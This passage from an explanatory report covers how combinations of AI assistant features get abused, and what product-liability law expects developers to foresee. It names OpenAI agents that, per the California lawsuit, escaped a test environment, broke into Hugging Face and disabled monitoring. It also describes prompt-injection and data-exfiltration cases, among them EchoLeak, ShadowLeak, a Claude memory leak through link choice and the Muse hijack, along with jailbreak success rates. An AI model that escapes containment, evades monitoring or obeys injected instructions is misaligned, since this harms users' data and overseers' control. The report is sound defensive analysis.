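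The distinction affects what a company should fix. Checks on people who publish characters could have stopped the chatbot imitating Jennifer Crecente but would not have affected Billie. Meta could have made Billie less deceptive without restricting any user, by having it admit to being a chatbot and blocking messages in which it gave out a street address.

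## Tool calls and harmless features combined

The problem with Billie came from one persona, but sometimes features are harmful only in combination. Suppose an assistant can read incoming email, search its user's mailbox and send replies. A stranger could email it instructions to find private information in the mailbox and send it back. This attack requires all three features, so a team that reviewed them one at a time, or even two at a time, could reasonably approve them all.

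The "Summarize with AI" buttons needed two features, pre-filled prompts and memory. Stealing private data usually takes three.

### The three-part pattern

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the usual combination of access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make the assistant fetch the data and send it out.

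Loading a web page or an image, or clicking a link, sends a request to someone's server, and that request can carry information. A team that lists only "send email" and "post message" as ways its product can send data will therefore miss several others. Some features also fill more than one role. A web browser brings in outside content and makes outgoing requests, so an assistant that can browse needs only access to private data to complete the pattern.

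Willison lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. That was probably the easiest part to change, since nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore hidden instructions, and people use these assistants because they can work with private data.

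The pattern has kept appearing. Willison reported that in late 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a web page disguised as a technical guide could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect passwords and code, then use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the pattern into a design rule, and credits Willison as an inspiration. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

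- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them.

Meta's rule differs from Willison's version mainly by including sensitive systems and changes of any kind. If a stranger's message makes an assistant unlock a front door, this breaks Meta's rule because the lock is a sensitive system and opening it is a change. The case doesn't match Willison's pattern because no private data has left the house.

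Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders. It could work without real data, as in a test environment. Or it could write only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft. The first option offers less protection than it seems to, since an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account. The second is useless to someone who wants help with their own inbox.

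An agent can also switch between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe, as Meta acknowledges. An assistant that reads a malicious page can still give its user false information. Planting a recommendation, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons tried to do, also requires only two.

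### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed how an outsider could obtain a company's internal information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, without an employee clicking anything. The attack, called *EchoLeak*, combined Copilot's ability to read email from outsiders, its access to the company's files and messages, and a feature of its replies that could trigger an outgoing web request. It put at risk the company and anyone whose information was in its files.

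*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

A similar attack had come to light in February 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), it also began with an email and used Copilot's access to the inbox, but no data left until the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Anyone who had studied the earlier attack could have asked what else in a Copilot reply might contact an outside server, and whether it could do so without a click.

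*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind that needed no click. "Real-world" here means that researchers attacked a product in commercial use, not that anyone lost data. Researchers also demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. OpenAI fixed that problem in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

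A lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, though. In ShadowLeak, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing unusual. Microsoft and OpenAI can examine their own records, but outsiders have to rely on what those companies report.

### Claude's memory and the web

Anthropic's Claude keeps a summary of a user's recent conversations, which the software adds to each new conversation. It can also open web pages and search older conversations on request. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) showed that a malicious website could use Claude's memory and browsing together to learn private facts about a visitor. Paul considered the memory system secure in itself and examined what happened when an assistant with that memory could browse.

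Anthropic had foreseen the obvious attack, in which a page tells Claude to put private data into a web address and visit it. So it let Claude open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. Willison (2025) had judged that, of the available restrictions, barring the model from opening addresses it had made up protected best against common forms of data theft.

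Permission to follow links still let an attacker extract data, because a website's owner chooses its links and can see which ones a visitor opens. Every request Claude made obeyed the rule, but its choice of links revealed information about the user. Paul, who was also the user, received his own name, employer and home city on his server. Many websites ask for a person's home city as a security question, so these details could help a thief get into other accounts.

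Paul demonstrated the attack on a single account, and nothing in the write-up suggests that anyone used it against other people. Anyone who had memory switched on and asked Claude to visit such a site could have been at risk. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened. Users can still paste in an address or have Claude search for the page, but Claude can no longer click from page to page through a site, which some research tasks require.

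### Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse works through the accounts a user connects to it and can make purchases, so it has all three properties in Meta's rule and needs supervision. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer, where a layer called Sentinel checks outgoing traffic and asks for approval when necessary.

The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the security firm NebuSec showed a malicious web page could copy a user's conversations and memories to an outside server, and alter them, without any request for approval. The researchers then extended the attack and reached the stored logins for the user's connected accounts, but they did not reach other users' machines.

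Muse is only partly a case of harmless features combined, because the attack also depended on three software flaws. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) traces one to the browser that Muse uses for tasks such as converting web pages to PDFs. Another made Sentinel misclassify some outgoing requests, and the third, in the Linux operating system, gave the researchers control of the whole machine. Programmers can patch all three, but the combination of features determined how much damage the flaws could do. An attacker who exploited a PDF converter on a computer with no chats or passwords would have gained much less.

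The page attacked the browser directly, without having to manipulate the model, so a team that tested Muse only with hidden instructions would have missed the attack. KIberblick advises testers to try malicious files and pages in minor functions such as export and preview. NebuSec said each of Muse's controls had worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with Sentinel sorting requests wrongly.

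NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed all the flaws before the findings appeared on 20 November. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when KIberblick and The Hacker News published their reports. KIberblick writes that, according to NebuSec, no real users were affected, while The Hacker News says NebuSec's account doesn't establish whether anyone took user data before the fixes. The demonstration itself harmed nobody, but someone else could have found the flaws first.

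### Counting the combinations

All three attacks seem obvious afterwards, but a team looking for them in advance has to consider many combinations of features. A product with 12 features has 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2) and 220 triples (12 × 11 × 10 ÷ 6). At five minutes each, the pairs would take five and a half hours to discuss and the triples more than 18 hours.

The three-part pattern shortens the list. Suppose four of the features read outside content, three others hold private data, three more can send something out, and the last two do none of these. A matching triple has one feature from each of the first three groups, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, about a sixth of all possible triples.

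By the same calculation, adding or removing one way to send things out would change the number of matching triples by 12. Removing all three existing ways would leave no matching triples, whatever the assistant could read or remember. This is another reason companies so often fix these problems by removing the ways to send things out.

Real features overlap more than this. Suppose the product still has four features that read, three that hold private data and three that send, but email belongs to all three groups. Email alone then completes the pattern. The number of triples that cover all three roles rises to 67, but 55 of those are email plus any two other features. The team should examine email by itself and then the 12 matching triples that don't include it. Willison's example is a tool that connected assistants to the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public comments from strangers,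 open private code and publish changes.

Even 36 triples take a lot of testing. If each needs 149 tests, as the kitchen assistant did for a 1-in-50 failure, the total is 5,364, before testing different wordings. A team can automate much of this, but it would take less work to block the route out with ordinary code and test the block.

### Harm that needs no data to leave

The remaining 184 triples may still be unsafe, because the pattern only describes data theft by an outsider, and much of the abuse in AI products takes other forms.

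An outsider can make an agent act without stealing anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run commands on a computer after it was asked to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% for three versions of the attack, but Rehberger ran each version only five times. The commands were harmless, but an attacker could have chosen ones that delete files.

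False information can also do harm. The abuse of Grok combined photo editing with public replies, and required neither private data nor an outsider's instructions. In the kitchen assistant example, Alan uses his own account to change the time of Ruth's interview, and no data leaves the house.

A team could use the pattern to decide which triples to test first, then go through all 66 pairs with a broader question: "Who could use these two together to hurt someone?" The pairs would include photo editing with public replies, and pre-filled prompts with memory. At five minutes per pair, the review would take five and a half hours, which is reasonable, particularly as most pairs will need less time.

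### Apps with more abilities than their makers intended

Counting combinations only works if the team knows what its product can do. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, argues that traditional developers build each function, whereas developers who build an app on a language model start with all the model's abilities and have to restrict the unwanted ones.

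The researchers collected descriptions of 807,207 such apps from four platforms, with data from 2024. They selected the 50 most popular on each platform and tested the 199 that were still available. They gave each app tasks meant for other kinds of app, such as a coding problem for a weather app, and counted it as exceeding its limits if it completed tasks from at least 15 categories. They also gave the apps malicious requests, first as written and then reworded with known jailbreak techniques. A language model judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with it in 283 of 300 sampled cases.

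| Platform | Apps tested | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Did a malicious task as written | Did a reworded malicious task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs (OpenAI) | 50 | 49 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze (ByteDance) | 50 | 35 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder (Baidu) | 49 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 144 (72%) | 17 (9%) | 178 (89%) |

At least 181 apps must have either done tasks from many categories or done something malicious, not 178 as the paper's summary states. The last column alone adds up to 178, and on OpenAI's platform more apps exceeded their limits than completed a reworded malicious task.

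The 72% measures how many apps exceeded their purpose, not how many caused harm. If a recipe app also explains algebra, the worst result may be a slightly larger bill for whoever runs it. The 89% is more worrying, although an app counted if it complied with even one malicious request, and the researchers tried up to three times when an app refused. The platforms may also have changed their models since then.

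In a separate test, the researchers added misleading text to material that six openly available models had to assess. For example, they altered a CV so that an unsuitable candidate would pass. The models gave wrong answers in 24% to 36% of 2,790 cases. An employer could hire the wrong person this way without any data leaving the company.

Some apps had features that their developers had not chosen. Baidu's platform added a map tool by default, and the researchers found it in 258 apps, including one for divorce counselling. They judged that 117 of these apps had no use for it. OpenAI's platform supplied web search and image generation by default. A developer who never chose web search may not realise that the app reads text written by strangers, and would leave web search out when counting combinations of features.

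When the researchers told test apps what to refuse, the apps completed 5% to 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks, depending on the platform and model. Apps with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a quiz with ten set questions, resisted these tasks much better.

Outside the laboratory, people do exploit apps that will answer anything, and they can do so without extracting private data. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI products so that other programs can use it, most of them dating from 2026. One used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer support chatbot to power coding tools. The companies that run the services pay for the computing, but the study counts projects and doesn't measure how much those companies pay.

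### Separate, ask or narrow

A developer who finds a dangerous combination of features can keep them separate, ask the user before the product sends anything out, or limit what each feature can do.

Separating the features gives the best protection against data theft, because the assistant can't reveal data it has no access to. Anthropic could have switched off Claude's memory whenever Claude opened a web page, but then someone planning a holiday who wanted Claude to consider a child's nut allergy while looking at restaurants would have to type it in again. Meta's research agent, which browses without access to private data, has the same drawback. Separation is least inconvenient when the features serve different tasks, as with the map in the divorce counselling app.

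Asking the user for approval keeps every feature available but causes interruptions. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly and that approval is disruptive for an agent working in the background, but it gives no figure for how often people confirm blindly. Rare attacks also discourage careful reading. Someone who approves 30 actions a day will approve nearly 11,000 a year, and if only one of those came from an attacker, approving was the right choice for all the rest.

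Companies are already reducing how often agents ask for permission. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that lets the agent proceed without asking about each step, and Willison reports that Anthropic made it the default for several paid plans in 2026. Rehberger says Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature backed by a "best-effort" classifier, and said the behaviour he reported was working as designed. Users who assume auto mode is a firm barrier may be taking more risk than they realise.

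Requiring the user's approval still has some value. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold rated the problem high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

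How much an approval step helps depends on what it shows the user. A draft email shows the recipient and the text, so an attentive person can spot a stranger's address. A request to open a web page shows only a link. In Paul's demonstration, a user who had to approve each page would have seen a series of ordinary links on the site they had asked Claude to visit. In the Muse attack, no approval request appeared.

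Narrowing permissions doesn't rely on the user's attention. Amazon stopped its business assistant from displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*, and Anthropic limited the addresses Claude could open. Both companies kept the assistant's access to private data, which is probably what users would miss most. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine what it may do there. An agent that needs to read a calendar, for example, shouldn't also be able to invite strangers to meetings.

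The software should enforce these limits, because instructions and filters sometimes fail. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 different emails would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But limits in code can have gaps too, as the link-following rule did. In 2025, Willison noted another gap in Anthropic's tool, which trusted addresses in the user's messages, where developers often paste outside text.

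A sensibly designed email assistant could reply freely to people the user already writes to, load no outside images, and ask for approval only before sending something to a new address. The user would see a few requests a week instead of 30 a day, and would have more reason to read them. This design wouldn't stop a leak to a known contact whose account an attacker controlled.

No company can design such limits for combinations it never sees. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect assistants to tools, lets users add tools from different makers. Each maker may have tested its own tool thoroughly without knowing that a customer would pair it with a mailbox. Willison advises users to avoid the three-part combination entirely, but to do that they must recognise that data can leave through an image or a link. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they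 have, so that the assistant's software could request approval when the tools a user selects have all three between them. The declarations would have to be accurate, and an accurate declaration for an ordinary email tool would list all three properties before the user added any other tool.

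## What the law expects developers to foresee

If a customer connects two harmless tools and the combination leads to harm, a court may ask whether the tools' makers should have expected it. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is the legal and engineering term for use that a maker doesn't intend but should anticipate.

### From factory machines to AI

The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write international safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 12100, a standard for machinery, gives examples such as an operator who loses concentration or takes the easiest way to finish a job. Nobody in these examples means any harm. Designers should remove a hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and rely on warnings only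 for the danger that remains.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act adapts the definition. It covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This wording is not limited to careless behaviour, so it can include a stalker's. "Other systems" could include the tools a customer connects to an assistant.

The company that provides a system largely sets its intended purpose through instructions, advertising and technical documents. As a result, abuse such as watching a partner through a home security camera may match the advertised purpose so closely that, under the Act, it is a risk of the product's ordinary use rather than "misuse".

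### The duty for high-risk systems

The Act requires providers to analyse foreseeable misuse only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks of intended use, then evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which mentions only intended use. Read alone, that clause would let a provider evaluate the risks of a misuse without addressing them.

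However, a later paragraph of Article 9 requires providers to design out the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as is technically feasible. *Recital 65*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, also assumes that providers will take measures against misuse. It says providers should describe foreseeable misuse in the instructions, but doesn't require them to give the system extra training to prevent it.

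Instructions can help when the reader isn't the abuser. For example, a provider of software that scores CVs could foresee that candidates will hide text in them, and could warn recruiters so that they can check for it. A warning wouldn't protect someone whose former partner uses a messaging assistant to pursue them, because only the former partner would see it.

That assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk anyway, and neither would the kitchen assistant or Tay. The EU's ban on nudification systems also depends on foreseeable outcomes, but it applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

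No provider has to follow Article 9 yet. An amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems on the Act's list, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, they begin on 2 August 2028.

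### Compensation in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for harm. The national rules that implement it apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which was previously disputed. This includes software that runs in the cloud, but not free open-source software supplied outside a business.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

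The directive's recitals count misuse as foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and mention children and inattentive machine operators. A company could argue that stalking is never reasonable and so falls outside this wording. The victim could reply that the test is the safety the public expects, and that people expect an assistant not to help a stranger reach them after they have blocked him. Under the directive, a company's liability for a defect also isn't reduced even if a third party helped cause the damage. Courts have not yet decided how these provisions apply together.

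Many victims of feature abuse would still get nothing under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. If a chatbot altered a woman's photo, she would need medical evidence of psychological harm, or would have to sue under another law.

### Product liability in the United States

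American product liability is mostly state law, and it has long taken foreseeable misuse into account. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit injuries from collisions because collisions are foreseeable. The court rejected the company's argument that it didn't make cars to collide.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, does not require sellers to guard against every conceivable use and abuse. To prove that a design is defective, the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states, including California, also let a jury consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

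American courts disagree on whether software is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as physical goods, but allows courts to include other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Online services have relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects them from liability for what their users post.

Whether a lawsuit over an ordinary feature can proceed depends heavily on how the claim is framed, as two cases show. Matthew Herrick's ex-boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send hundreds of men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app's design was defective because it lacked safeguards against this, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons' car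 had reached 123 miles per hour, and they died in a crash shortly after one of them opened the filter. The parents' claim concerned what Snap had built and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. The court didn't decide whether the filter was defective.

A chatbot's maker has a weaker Section 230 defence than Grindr, because its own model writes the replies. The Next Web (2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In 2025, the judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

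### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two of the ten counts in Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI are for product liability, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* considers these the most consequential. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, other plaintiffs could use the same approach. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. Use by children below a product's age limit is a classic example of foreseeable misuse, so the age limit alone may be a poor defence. OpenAI told NPR, in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, that it uses age prediction and gives users a more protective version when it isn't confident of their age.

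On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say that whistleblowers' warnings should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers.

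Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI points to its parental controls and break reminders, and says no system is perfect. That reply would matter more in a negligence case, where the issue is whether the company took reasonable care, than against a charge of misleading customers.

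California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

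This isn't a case of misuse, since nobody outside OpenAI used the agents to hurt anyone, but it shows what counts as evidence of foreseeability. Only incidents before July can show that OpenAI should have expected the attack. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), California also cites OpenAI's later reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those reports may support an order about future conduct, but they are weak evidence of what the company should have foreseen in July.

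According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". If every major lab knows about the problem, suing only one of them may be unfair, but the problem is also harder to call unforeseeable. All ten state suits are at an early stage, and their claims are unproven.

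### Foreseeable by whom, and in what detail?

The law judges foreseeability by what a reasonable maker would have expected, and American courts generally hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. A company therefore gains little by saying that nobody on its team thought of a misuse. The *Spy-oT* experiments weaken that excuse further, because ordinary people found such misuses just by exploring. But jurors already know what happened, and hindsight makes harm look more predictable than it was.

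Whether a misuse is foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Nearly every product on sale could foreseeably be used to hurt someone, but nobody can foresee the exact words of a particular threat. Courts usually choose a level of detail between these two. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court held the workers' employer liable because a lamp could foreseeably burn a child, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

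A good misuse case is specific enough for a team to decide what to do about it. For example, "A former partner uses daily reminders to get past a block" identifies a person, a function and a harm. A case as general as "harass people" would make every messaging product foreseeably dangerous.

A company can foresee that some users will be violent without being able to identify them, but once it has seen alarming messages from one account, the dispute is about what it should have done next. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting, according to The Straits Times.

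### What a company must do about it

A company that foresees a misuse doesn't have to take every possible precaution against it. A maker of kitchen knives knows that some customers will stab people, but nobody can make a blade that cuts only food. In negligence cases, judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

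Suppose the messaging assistant has 2 million users, and each year one in 20,000 uses its daily reminders to pursue someone who has broken off contact. That makes 100 victims a year. If the harm to each is valued at $15,000, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year. A limit of one reminder would prevent nearly all of it. If the limit cost $400,000 a year in lost subscriptions, the company would be careless not to introduce it. Having staff check every recipient would prevent the same harm, but the formula wouldn't require this if it cost $10 million.

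Real companies seldom have such figures, and fear is hard to value in money. The formula still helps a team compare two fixes, because the team can often tell which is cheaper even if it can't estimate the harm.

### A product that can do almost anything

These rules work best for products with a few functions. A general chatbot can draft a eulogy, so someone could request one for a living person and send it as a threat. The company could have imagined this and thousands of other misuses. If every imaginable misuse counted as reasonably foreseeable, the word "reasonably" would add nothing, and the company would be responsible for whatever its users did with the chatbot.

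Past events can help narrow the range. Complaints, news reports and failed tests show that a misuse is more than theoretical. A company's own rules can show this too, because a company prohibits uses it expects somebody to attempt. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee conversations about suicide, because its policies address self-harm. It could more plausibly say that it hadn't foreseen the threatening eulogy.

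The duty to act narrows the range further. Even if the company had foreseen the eulogy, it couldn't have blocked it without also refusing bereaved people, whose requests would look the same. It has better options for the functions it built around the model, where it can cap reminders, separate household memories or stop links from writing to memory. Each of these is the kind of reasonable alternative design that American courts look for. With chatbots, the argument should mostly be about whether a workable precaution existed, because foreseeability will often be easy to prove.

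### When the analysis becomes evidence

Some lawyers might advise a company not to write down how people could abuse its products, because a victim's lawyer could later show the document to a jury. This risk is real, and a company that investigates less gives its opponents less to quote. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and that fixes were cheap. Florida accuses OpenAI of ignoring internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reports, and California cites research that OpenAI chose to publish.

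Not knowing about a misuse protects a company less than this suggests. A court can find that the company should have known about it even if no company document mentions it, and former employees can testify about warnings that nobody wrote down. Under the EU's new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. Providers of high-risk systems will have to document their analysis in any case.

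A written analysis can also help the company that wrote it. If a team foresaw that daily reminders could be abused, compared three fixes and chose one for stated reasons, the record is good evidence of reasonable care, even if the fix later failed. The analysis hurts the company most when it describes a serious danger and a cheap remedy that the company ignored, and in that case the victim has a fair claim to see it.

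The objection is stronger against long lists of imagined misuses with no recorded decisions. Such lists give a team little help and make it look as if the company ignored hundreds of warnings. Each entry should record what the team decided, why, and who will check whether the decision still makes sense. Sending the analysis through a lawyer wouldn't reliably keep it secret, because American legal privilege protects requests for legal advice but not the facts about how a product behaves.

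## Would these methods have caught the known incidents?

This section uses five documented incidents to check whether misuse cases, affordance analysis and abusability analysis would have found the misuses in time. The incidents are Tay's repetition of users' words, Grok's edits of other people's photos, chatbots that impersonated real people, recommendations that companies planted in assistants' memories, and EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot.

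A fair test has two conditions. The team may use only what the public or the company knew before the release, and a question that the method prescribes must lead them to identify the abuse. Describing the abuse in the method's format afterwards doesn't count, because a skilled writer can turn almost any news story into a misuse case.

A team using misuse cases asks who could use a function the product is meant to have to harm someone. In affordance analysis, the team asks what a design invites different people to do, and in abusability analysis, it asks what testers find when they play an abuser and a victim. In the table, "yes" means that a competent team would probably have found the abuse by asking the method's question, and "partly" means that the team would also have needed an idea the method doesn't supply.

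| Incident | Misuse cases | Affordance analysis | Abusability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's echoes | Partly. The function would be on the team's list only if a developer had written it. | Yes. Anyone who could influence Tay's replies could influence what Microsoft's account published. | Yes. Testers playing trolls would have tried commands, and a user found this one on the first afternoon. |
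| Grok's edits of other people's photos | Yes. "Edit the photo in a post" doesn't require the photo to be the user's own. | Yes. The design made editing easy for strangers and didn't ask the person in the photo. | Yes. The tester playing the victim has to look for a way to prevent or undo the edit. |
| Personas of real people | Yes. "Create a character" accepts anyone's name and photo. | Yes. An open box for a name allows impersonation as easily as invention. | Yes. The victim's part shows that someone without an account might never learn of the chatbot. |
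| Planted recommendations | Partly. The abuse needs two functions, and the method starts from one at a time. | Partly. The analyst has to think of the link's author as well as the person who clicks. | Partly. The team has to add a threat model for a company that wants recommendations. |
| EchoLeak | Partly. "Read email" leads to a hostile sender, but not to the route by which data could leave. | No. Nothing on the screen shows that a reply can contact an outside server. | No. The method is meant for ordinary users, and this attack took technical skill. |

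All eight "yes" verdicts concern incidents in which people used the product's ordinary interface. The methods do worse when an outsider acts through a link or an email, because the team examines an interface the outsider never uses.

A team would have done better on EchoLeak with Willison's three-part pattern, but the first condition excludes that pattern because Willison described it in June 2025, after EchoLeak became public. The condition does allow the individual cases behind the pattern, which began in April 2023, several months before Microsoft put its office Copilot on general sale.

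Newer methods designed for generative AI don't clearly fill the gap. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried three of them on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods identified different threats and gave limited help with human-centred security problems and risks from suppliers' software. The study compared the results with a standard list of ten risks, so it shows which known categories the methods cover, not whether they would predict an attack.

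### Two misuse cases from before the event

The misuse cases below use only what a team could have known from the functions themselves.

| Field | Photo editing by a public chatbot | Memory and pre-filled links |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Humiliate someone with an altered photo | Get a company recommended without the user's knowledge |
| Included use cases | Edit the photo in a post | Open a prepared prompt; save what the user asks the assistant to remember |
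| Misuser | Anyone with an account, who needs no technical skill | A marketing department with a website |
| Preconditions | The chatbot edits photos for people who didn't post them | The assistant treats the link's text as the user's own words and saves without asking |
| Basic path | The misuser asks for a degrading version of a photo. The chatbot publishes it under the original post. | The user clicks for a summary. The prepared text also asks the assistant to favour the company. The user later asks for advice. |
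| Harm | The person's friends and followers see the picture, and copies may survive its removal | The user relies on biased advice and can't tell why it was biased |
| Wanted guarantee | No stranger can publish an altered picture of a person under that person's own post | Only text that the user wrote or approved can change the memory |

One engineer could have filled in the photo-editing column in a few minutes. The memory column would have been harder because different teams may have built the two functions, and each team would have listed only its half of the abuse.

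Neither case indicates how widespread the abuse would be. A team that wrote the photo-editing case might have expected a few hundred abusive pictures, and nothing in the method would have corrected that estimate. A company can fail to find an abuse, or find it and fail to recognise its importance.

### Unseen, ranked low or shipped anyway

When a company releases a feature that people then abuse, either nobody saw the abuse coming, somebody saw it but gave it a low priority, or the company understood the danger and released the feature anyway. Misuse cases and the other methods mainly help with the first problem. Warnings with known dates give some indication of which explanation fits each incident.

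Microsoft called Tay's repeating of users' words an oversight, which suggests that nobody anticipated it. A public warning had come the year before, when Gawker Media got Coca-Cola's bot to repeat *Mein Kampf*. A team could easily have known about that prank without connecting it to a chatbot that wrote most of its own sentences.

EchoLeak is a narrower oversight. Microsoft knew that a hostile email could make Copilot leak data, since it had fixed an attack of that kind in July 2024, but apparently nobody there had found the route EchoLeak used.

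Character.AI and Meta both had rules against impersonation, so somebody at each company had thought of it. Freed and colleagues had already listed fake profiles among the tools of abusive partners in 2018, and the Grindr case had reached a federal appeals court in 2019. Both companies left prohibited chatbots online until other people complained or asked about them, which suggests that enforcement was a low priority.

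It is harder to tell whether these methods would have caught the planted recommendations. Rehberger showed in 2024 that outside text could plant false memories in ChatGPT, but the memory feature had already been released. The finding could have helped companies that later added memory or pre-filled links, though there is no public record of whether any of them considered the two features together.

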